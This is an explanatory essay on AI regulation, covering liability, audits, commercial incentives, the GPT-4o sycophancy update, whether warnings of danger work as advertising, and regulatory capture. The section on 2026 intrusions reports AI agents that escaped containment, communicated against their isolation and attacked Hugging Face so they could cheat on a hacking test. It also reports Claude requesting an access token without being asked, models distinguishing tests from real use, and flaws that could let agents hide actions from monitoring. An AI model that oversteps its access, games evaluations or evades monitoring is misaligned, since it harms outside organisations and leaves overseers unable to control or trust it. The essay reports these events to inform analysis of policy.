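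How well a licence works depends on how much harm one person can do. Suppose 1,000 criminals apply and the checks stop 95% of them. If each would have committed small frauds, the checks prevent about 95% of the harm, but if any one of the remaining 50 could shut down a power grid, the danger is still serious. Licences can also exclude useful people, such as a volunteer who maintains free software and has no employer to vouch for them. They don't stop criminals from using a model they have stolen or downloaded.

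Independent audits address Shavell's first condition by giving outsiders some of the company's knowledge. Audits suit hidden dangers, such as weak protection against theft or tests the company never ran. Bommasani and colleagues also want legal protection for outside researchers who test models, so that a company can't choose all of its examiners.

Audits can deter carelessness with smaller fines by making detection more likely. If a company has a 2% chance of being caught and faces a $1 million fine, its expected penalty is $20,000. Raising the chance to 50% increases that to $500,000. Without the higher chance of detection, the fine would have to be $25 million to have the same effect. Curl and Rozenshtein add that certainty of punishment deters much more than severity, though they draw on research about crime, and companies may respond differently.

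An audit covers only what its standard requires, at the time the auditor visits. An audit of the model may also miss problems in how people use it, such as hospital staff who have stopped checking its answers.

### Rules on the model or on its uses

A rule on the model, such as a requirement to test its hacking skill, binds the developer however customers use the model. A rule on use binds whoever applies the model to a particular task, such as a lender that uses it to score loan applicants.

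Curl and Rozenshtein argue that rules closer to the start of the supply chain are blunter. A model that can discuss viruses in detail may help someone make a weapon or a vaccine, and a ban on that ability stops both. A rule on use can prohibit the weapon and allow the vaccine, but somebody has to monitor users to enforce it. Child sexual abuse material, by contrast, is harmful in every context, so developers can block it without losing legitimate uses.

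Rules on models also miss many harms that have already happened. Hoffmann warns that such rules could neglect failures of human oversight and harm from systems that don't suit their setting. In Arkansas, a right to appeal and a duty to check the home-care program's results would have helped more than any test of a powerful model.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broader case against controlling models in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, which leaves time to adapt. Safety depends heavily on context a model lacks. A request for a persuasive email may not show whether it is for marketing or fraud, but the recipient's email provider can check the sender and scan the links. They therefore favour resilience, meaning stronger defences and faster recovery, and rules for particular sectors.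 They think attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands would fail as costs fell, and would concentrate power in the meantime.

This argument works well for medical errors, biased lending and much ordinary fraud, where a hospital, a lender or a bank can add safeguards. It is weaker for a general-purpose model that operates in every sector at once. Ball's example is AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If each case took an investigator five days, police would need 50,000 investigators to keep up, while the developer might be able to stop many of the frauds with one change.

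Rules on use also bind only those who use a system. If an agent escapes during its developer's own tests, no hospital, bank or customer has deployed it, and a sector regulator may have no authority over the developer. The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 make this a practical concern. In such cases, the developer has to bear the duty to test and contain the system.

Controls on models may not last, however. Ball estimates that an expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, something that costs $10 million today would cost $100,000 in two years, and many more people could build it. Restricting a model could still support resilience by giving hospitals and power companies time to repair their systems, though it would achieve much less if nobody used that time.

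Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, because a threshold based on today's best models soon covers ordinary ones and can miss new training methods. He proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers who volunteer to meet a higher standard of care. In return, the developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

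Shavell's conditions suggest that the loss from this exchange would be small for cybercrime, because victims rarely know which model the criminals used and so seldom sue its developer. The loss could be much larger for chatbots. OpenAI has described Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT before his suicide as misuse, and a law that defined misuse that broadly could end suits like the one his parents brought.

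## How do commercial incentives affect the harms, and what companies say about danger?

AI companies can profit from features that hurt people, and from releasing a model before they have finished testing it. Warning about danger can help a company persuade investors that its model is powerful, but it can also scare off customers and attract regulators. Incentives therefore explain a good deal about why companies cause harm, but they are much less useful for judging whether the companies' warnings are true.

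### How harm can be profitable

Suppose a companion app makes its characters plead with users who try to leave. The longer conversations bring in an extra $2 per user a year, but the lost sleep and isolation do $3 of harm to the average user. That harm is an externality, meaning it falls on users rather than the company, so the company has a reason to keep the feature even though it does more harm than it earns. Lawsuits may not change that. If the company expected to pay 30 cents for each dollar of harm, as in the earlier example, it would pay 90 cents per user and still be $1.10 better off.

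The strength of this incentive depends on how the company makes money. A company that sells advertising earns more the longer people use its app. One that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every reply, so it can lose money on its heaviest users. But it needs subscribers to renew, and someone who has grown attached to a chatbot is likely to renew.

Competition creates a separate problem. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to spend three more months testing a model. The table shows one company's profit, and the other faces the same choices.

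| | Rival keeps testing | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps testing | $100 million | $40 million |
| Company releases now | $140 million | $70 million |

Each company earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and earn $70 million each, although each would have earned $100 million if both had waited, and the public gets two poorly tested models. A rule that made both wait would leave them better off. The threat of liability would do the same if early release added more than $40 million to what each company expected to pay for accidents, because both would then keep testing.

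According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an Astral Codex Ten post that defends the sincerity of warnings about AI, Dario Amodei feared in 2017 that companies in an arms race would neglect safety, and he hoped they would cooperate. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked at OpenAI at the time. Page Hedley, a lawyer he hired as an adviser, proposed a coalition of AI laboratories. Hedley later recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. This is one participant's memory of an internal dispute, but it matches the incentive in the table.

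### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that caused GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company explained a week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

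The fault came from how OpenAI refines its models. The model writes replies to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

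A small change in how much weight training gives to user approval can change which reply it favours. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval counts 0.4 times as much as quality, the honest reply has the higher total, 10 to 9.6. If approval counts 0.6 times as much, the flattering reply has the higher total, 11.4 to 11, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

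OpenAI could have stopped the release when some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company's standard tests looked good, and so did a small user trial, which tracks measures such as ratings and usage patterns. The release process had no test for flattery, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

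Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for model behaviour already had an entire section against flattery. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The case is strong evidence that a company can make a product worse by training it to win approval, even when the company's own policy forbids the result. It is weaker evidence about the role of commercial incentives. OpenAI doesn't say that it wanted longer conversations or that it rushed because of a rival's launch, and thumbs-up ratings don't directly produce revenue. But approval and usage both indicate whether people will come back, and a consumer product's revenue depends on that. The number of people the update hurt is unknown. Adam Raine died two weeks before its release, so it played no part in his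 death, although his parents' lawsuit concerns the same model.

### Incentives that favour safety

OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, before any court or regulator ordered it to. Reputational pressure worked quickly because anyone could see the flattery and post an example of it. Such pressure works much less well when the harm is hard to see, as with a biased loan program or slowly growing dependence. It also gives a company a reason to hide accidents it has failed to prevent.

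Business customers can be more demanding than the public. A bank that buys an AI agent can test it first, write penalties into the contract and switch to a competitor if the agent deletes records. A developer that earns most of its money from such customers has a good reason to make its models reliable. But customers protect their own interests, and a lender may accept a program that wrongly rejects good applicants as long as few borrowers default.

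Lawsuits can protect people who aren't customers. Character.AI, for example, limited what minors could do on its app while families were suing it. All these pressures work best on harms that someone can trace to a particular company.

### Are warnings of danger a form of advertising?

Many critics say that AI companies warn about extinction to make their products look powerful. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes the most persuasive version of this argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), where he argues that a warning can be true and still work as advertising. AI is extremely expensive to build and its profits remain uncertain, so the companies must persuade investors that it will transform the economy. Warning that AI could end civilisation suggests that it is also capable of routine office work. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope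 to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and Serazio thinks the warnings help that sale "intentional or not".

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues from the political left that insiders who warn of extinction are claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He also thinks the warnings distract from damage that AI is already doing.

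This version of the argument can hold even if the people giving the warnings mean them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that his former colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio can accept that, but he hasn't shown that the warnings bring in money. The themes he reports from his study of more than seventy television commercials for AI include efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs, which suggests that companies sell AI to consumers as a helpful tool. If talk of extinction does bring in money, it more likely comes from investors.

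### What technology executives actually say

In December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely collected public statements by the leaders of the largest technology companies in The Obsolete Newsletter. He found that Elon Musk was the only current leader of a large technology firm who had explicitly said that AI could cause human extinction. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and all nine had outperformed the American stock market since the release of ChatGPT. If talk of extinction were good for business, the companies that gain most from AI should talk about it most.

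Most of the others dismissed the danger or avoided the subject. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI that matches humans in every area. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called fear of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia had grown more than sevenfold by selling AI chips, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Two partial exceptions were Microsoft's chief technology officer, who signed a public statement on extinction risk, and Google's chief executive, who said that humanity might lose control of the technology.

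Lovely also found that leaders of the newer AI companies had become more optimistic about AI as their companies grew. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but his September 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction. Lovely attributes the change mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, though he acknowledges that some executives may have changed their minds.

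A reader objected that OpenAI, which began as a safety organisation, could have gained money and support from talk of extinction until playing down the risk became more profitable. Lovely largely agreed and said OpenAI had probably gained the most from such talk, but he guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015.

The survey is good evidence against an industry-wide plan to promote fear. It is weaker evidence about a start-up that needs billions of dollars before it has much to sell, because Microsoft and Nvidia were already highly profitable and had more to lose from new rules. Lovely also chose the quotations himself, so another researcher might have found a somewhat different balance.

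The Astral Codex Ten post adds two arguments against the advertising theory. The first is that people with nothing to sell are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, have warned of catastrophe, and Hinton did so after leaving Google. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company but says he isn't worried.

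The second argument is that several executives gave the same warnings before they had AI companies to promote. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, Musk in 2014 and Altman ten months before he co-founded OpenAI. This is persuasive evidence that they were sincere at the time. It doesn't show that they were right, or that they never exaggerated later.

Events in 2026 complicate Lovely's account. In 2024 he noticed Amodei becoming more optimistic in public, but on 12 September 2026 Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of bots could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to MK.ru's *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026), a Russian summary of a Guardian article. Supporters of the advertising theory can point out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. But AI agents had broken into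 several organisations that summer, so the timing fits real alarm equally well.

### How far to trust an interested party

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a self-interested warning should count:

new belief = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the probability someone assigns to the danger before the warning, a is the chance of hearing the warning if the danger is real, and b is the chance if it isn't. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Its maker would warn the public 90% of the time if it were dangerous and, because alarm attracts investors, 60% of the time if it weren't.

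Out of 100 such models, 20 would be dangerous, and companies would warn about 18 of those. They would also warn about 48 of the 80 safe models. Only 18 of the 66 warnings would be correct, so a warning should raise the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 27%.

Now suppose an independent laboratory tests the model, and its test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. It would flag the same 18 dangerous models but only 8 safe ones, so a positive result should raise belief that the model is dangerous to 69%. This test is more informative only because it raises fewer false alarms.

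The same formula applies to companies with other motives. All the rates in the table are illustrations.

| Evidence | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning from a company that gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Reassurance from a company that gains from calm | 80% | 95% | 17% |
| Warning from a company that loses money by giving it | 50% | 5% | 71% |
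| Positive result from an independent test | 90% | 10% | 69% |

Reassurances are also weak evidence when they serve the speaker's interests. Huang sells the chips used for AI, so his comparison of AI to a microwave oven should lower estimates of the danger only slightly.

Repeated warnings add little evidence when they come from executives who all need the same investors. Five warnings with the same rates would raise belief to 65% if they were independent, but the shared investors make them correlated. In the extreme case, where each executive would warn exactly when the others did, belief stays at 27%.

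Independent tests can also miss dangers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. This mainly weakens the evidence from a pass. With the original test, a pass would lower belief that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 3%. If models hid their abilities and the test caught only half of the dangerous ones, a pass would lower it only to 12%.

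### Pauses and a shelved release

A company's actions can be better evidence than its statements if the actions cost it money. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

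A company that invented a danger to impress investors would be less likely to delay its own products. But OpenAI's 11-day pause lasted only 3% of a year, and the company described it as covering training and internal use, so it may have cost few sales. OpenAI also had a legal reason to stop, because its agents had already broken into another firm's systems and a second intrusion could have led to lawsuits. The shelved release would cost more, but a company might also prefer to cite safety when a model was simply disappointing. Both decisions suggest that OpenAI's staff doubted they could contain the models, which is a much narrower claim than that the models threaten humanity.

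Security experts can check one result of the pause without trusting OpenAI. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted systems, and they found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the Brotli project has since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. Its programmers had fixed the underlying cause in February without knowing that it was a security problem, and had not released the fix.

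### What outsiders have confirmed about the intrusions

The best evidence about capability comes from the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was the first to report it, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company wrote that an autonomous system of AI agents had gained access to some of its internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data, and it didn't yet know whose agents were responsible.

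The attack on Hugging Face is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, because it showed that OpenAI didn't know what its own agents were doing. OpenAI found out on 20 July, a week after the attack, that the agents were its own, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also missed earlier warning signs. OpenAI could hardly have kept the intrusion quiet, because Hugging Face had already told the police and the public.

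OpenAI then invited outside investigators, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at its offices. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test, and they attacked to learn how it was scored so that they could cheat. They went ahead even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

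This evidence is more independent than a company statement, but less so than an outside test. The investigators took no payment, and they read about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI supplied the data, set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say they noted any important removals. They could not question the main model involved. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, another model that had taken part in the attack, to get through so much material, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

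The two accounts support each other because they rely on different evidence. Hugging Face saw what happened on its own servers, while the investigators saw what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face had some incentive to describe its attacker as sophisticated, but its main findings match records that only OpenAI held.

Anthropic has disclosed intrusions as well, though its own statements remain the main source for most of them.

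| Event in 2026 | What the agents reached | Who has described it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July | some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials, and parts of OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR and Redwood staff |
| Claude, disclosed in July | systems at three outside organisations | Anthropic |
| Claude, disclosed in September | systems at a fourth organisation | Anthropic |
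| Claude, disclosed in October | restricted data on websites, some of them run by American government agencies | Anthropic |
| Claude, the Georgia case | the state's total vote counts, but no individual voter records | Anthropic and Georgia officials, who disagreed about a paywall |

The disclosures in the second, third and fourth rows appear in *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (CBS News, 2026), *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) and *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026). According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so the problem isn't limited to the two that have disclosed the most about it.

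The Georgia case shows why a second account is useful. The Business Times' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude, while working on a statistics project, requested an access token without being told to and used it to get data normally available for a fee. The next day, according to Outlook India's *Claude AI, Georgia Voter Data and the 2026 US Midterms Paywall Dispute* (2026), Georgia's Secretary of State's office said that the data was free and that Anthropic had confirmed Claude hadn't bypassed a paywall. If so, Anthropic had made the event sound worse than it was. But the office had a reason to play it down, because an election was about a week away. Neither side disputes that Claude requested access without being asked and got the data.

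The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built the simulated attack on a corporate network described earlier, which GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both completed in some of their runs. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic quoted by MK.ru, stresses the institute's statement that Mythos can break into only small, weakly defended systems without human help. That is a good reason to doubt that agents could soon take over the internet, much of which runs on the well-protected computers of Amazon, Google and Cloudflare. But success against a small network is only a lower bound on what a model can do.

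Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, blames the July intrusion on poor human supervision and a "crazy" amount of computing power that only OpenAI has. If he is right, few criminals could repeat the attack today. More may be able to if AI capabilities keep getting cheaper as fast as Ball estimates.

### What remains unverified

A company's motive and the truth of its warning are separate questions that need different evidence. Internal emails about fundraising could show that an executive exaggerated a danger to attract investors, but not that the model was harmless. Nor can an executive's sincerity show that the model is dangerous. A victim and outside investigators have both described agents breaking into other organisations' computers, so the evidence for that harm no longer depends on AI companies' sincerity.

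The companies still have not disclosed the full extent of the problem. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but nobody has published a full list of what the agents reached or damaged. The METR and Redwood investigators did not examine how far the July intrusion went, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In October, METR and Redwood reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its products' safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

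The largest claims about AI's danger have the least support. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that nobody can confirm or refute such a figure. The July intrusion makes one part of Hubinger's fear more plausible by showing that agents can escape their developer's control and attack outsiders. But his estimate also depends on AI being able to do far greater damage and on people failing to stop it, and no test or incident so far has shown either.

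## Has industry captured AI regulation, and does talk of catastrophe help it?

AI companies have helped defeat or weaken several American bills. That alone doesn't show capture, because a government can have good reasons to drop a bill that companies dislike. When companies argue against rules, they seem to talk far more about innovation, red tape and foreign rivals than about human extinction. There is little evidence that warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms, but researchers have tested this mainly on the public and hardly at all on legislators.

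### Why an industry might want rules

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain the regulation they want, and that it works mainly to their advantage. It can, for example, protect them from competitors. Suppose a licensing rule raises the price of chatbots by $5 a year for 100 million people and earns five established companies an extra $100 million each. Each company could spend tens of millions lobbying for the rule and still profit, while hardly anyone would write to a politician over $5.

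Another economist, Bruce Yandle, pointed out that such rules often have sincere supporters too. He called the pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported those laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because legal shops were closed.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this model to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established AI companies as the bootleggers. The companies have a motive to seek protection because prices are falling quickly and about ten competitors are close behind the five or six that have taken turns in the lead. The institute accepts that many advocates are sincere, but thinks their warnings make it politically easier to pass rules that protect large firms.

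Regulation can protect large companies from smaller competitors when compliance costs don't shrink with the size of the company. If a rule costs every developer $2 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 20% for one earning $10 million. Lawmakers can prevent much of this disadvantage by exempting small firms. For a company at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, the same cost would be 0.4% of revenue.

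In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Dickinson (2026) cites Metcalf (2025) for three reasons why AI safety rules are easy to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. A regulator that can't test a model itself has to ask the developer which tests are reasonable. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should mostly leave AI to long-standing general law, such as fraud and injury law. That would avoid creating new opportunities for capture, but it would leave victims with the problems of proof and payment that make lawsuits over AI difficult.

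### Why an industry might want no rules

A company can also want the opposite, either no binding rules or rules too weak to burden it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), count both kinds of outcome as capture if industry influence caused them and they harm the public interest. By this definition, a company that persuades lawmakers to correct a badly drafted clause has not captured them.

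The test is hard to apply because people disagree about the public interest. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts, who named 14 goals for AI regulation. Almost all mentioned preventing harm, but some also mentioned innovation or competitiveness. A rule can serve one of these goals at the expense of another.

The right remedy depends on the kind of capture. Exempting small firms is a good remedy for rules that keep rivals out, but it does nothing about rules that are too weak for everyone. An accusation of capture can also be a form of lobbying, since a company that wants no rules can say that its competitors are behind them. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies that make this accusation.

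### How companies influence policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts most often said that companies influence policy by shaping which problems officials consider at all (15 interviews) and by direct advocacy (13). Influence over academics came up in ten interviews, the management of information in nine, and the companies' prestige and their influence over the media in seven each.

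Most of the experts feared weak rules or none, rather than rules that keep competitors out. Most also thought that industry had not yet captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about how much influence it had. These are informed opinions from a small group, and the interviewer had shown the experts a list of possible channels of industry influence, which may have affected their answers. The interviews are more useful because they took place before the main fights over state AI laws, which provide a test of what the experts expected.

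In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of industry influence, from lobbying to sponsoring research, and had two people check each of 100 news articles for them. The researchers drew 25 articles from their own collection and 75 from Reuters' coverage around three international AI summits. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about losing an AI race. Appeals to competitiveness came fourth, in 12.

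None of the 11 recurring justifications concerns extinction, although some of the articles were published in the weeks around the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where extreme risks were a main subject. This is evidence against the idea that companies resist regulation mainly by warning of catastrophe. It isn't conclusive, because someone looking for arguments against rules might not have counted a warning of catastrophe as one.

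The counts are also rough. The two readers at first chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled their differences by discussion. The counts depended heavily on where the articles came from, with lobbying appearing in 40% of those from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. One of the most common mechanisms was disregard for existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, but a company can break a law without having changed it in its favour. The researchers don't claim that any of the mechanisms caused a particular policy.

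### Safety research as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe a less obvious form of influence, in which companies use safety work to avoid binding rules. When California was considering SB 1047 in 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the "nascency" of the science of testing AI "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that it should help these "nascent" practices mature. Yew and Judge argue that such statements steer regulators towards voluntary standards and make the companies the authorities on what counts as safe.

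They found a similar pattern in privacy. Google told the EU that it should prioritize techniques that protect personal data, and that these would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to datasets. The techniques may protect users very well and still prevent regulators from examining the data directly.

Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety work is ineffective, and their examples show how it could weaken regulation, not how often it has. Amodei was right that testing was immature, since estimates of AI risk are still poor. But if nobody can test a model reliably, that is at least as good a reason to delay releasing it as to postpone the law.

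### What companies tell regulators in writing

American agencies publish requests for comment before they make rules, and anyone can reply. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies use their expertise to overwhelm officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea on 2,664 comments about AI that businesses, universities, individuals and others sent in response to 40 federal requests.

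They found almost the reverse. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work, but when they did, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

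These results show that businesses don't dominate the written evidence, but not whose comments agencies followed. A company that can get a private meeting with an official has less need to fill a comment with references. Tran and colleagues point out that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. They also think it inconsistent for companies to call for evidence-based policy while supplying so little evidence, and suggest the call may be a way to delay rules.

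### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that talk of catastrophe helps the industry capture regulation. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, writes that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI companies draw attention to future dangers so that present ones seem small. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in AI development in March 2023 but didn't pause. In September 2023, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and then praised American companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken the EU AI Act.

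The argument rests on the order of events and on an analogy with tobacco. Companies that were sincerely concerned might still have failed to pause because each feared that its rivals would carry on. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, kept its rules on discrimination and added duties for the most advanced models. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, after a campaign for delay that focused on simplification and competitiveness. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission had uncritically accepted the industry's call to simplify the Act.

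*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best direct test. In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some from Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be.

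Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which every group rated as much more likely than catastrophe. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines also raised ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed the usual standard of significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested. In the third and largest experiment, Hoes and Gilardi found a rise of 0.11 points on the same measure, which could easily be chance. The published figures for that experiment are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points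 to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but they found no good evidence of a large one. They measured reactions to a single set of headlines, and years of news coverage could have a different effect.

### Why legislators may differ from the public

A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a committee with time for ten hearings a year has to drop one subject to take up another, and it hears from lobbyists as well as voters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, therefore concludes that the experiments are evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts individuals from other AI harms, but leave open whether it affects official agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

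A House of Lords committee in Britain warned that exaggerated fears for humanity's existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee thought catastrophic risks were less likely but couldn't rule them out.

Events since 2023, when extinction became a common topic, give only limited support to the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. At the British summit that November, three of the four discussions of risk dealt mainly with extreme dangers. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. In autumn 2025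 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on catastrophic risk and, two weeks later, SB 243 on companion chatbots.

None of this shows what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots, because he thought it might amount to a ban. Trade groups had opposed the bill, and were able to fight this rule on present harms without relying on talk of catastrophe.

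Warnings of extinction may also fail to raise public concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations and want the public to demand regulation, so they have an interest in the subject. But their result suggests that people who fear extinction could win more support for AI rules by also talking about present harms.

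### The fights over state laws

Most large AI companies did not support the state bills on advanced models, which suggests they were not seeking safety rules to keep rivals out. The table gives the main sides in four disputes.

| Dispute | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | AI safety groups, Elon Musk and, cautiously, Anthropic | OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz |
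| SB 53, California, 2025 | AI safety groups and Anthropic | trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, Congress, 2025 | lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Anthropic's chief executive and 40 state attorneys general |
| Election spending against state AI rules, from 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI | a rival group to which Anthropic gave $20 million |

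Opposition to SB 1047 fits the second goal, the absence of rules. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, observes in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that large parts of the industry fought the bill even though it covered only a very narrow class of models. OpenAI argued in an August 2024 letter that the bill would slow innovation and that safety rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

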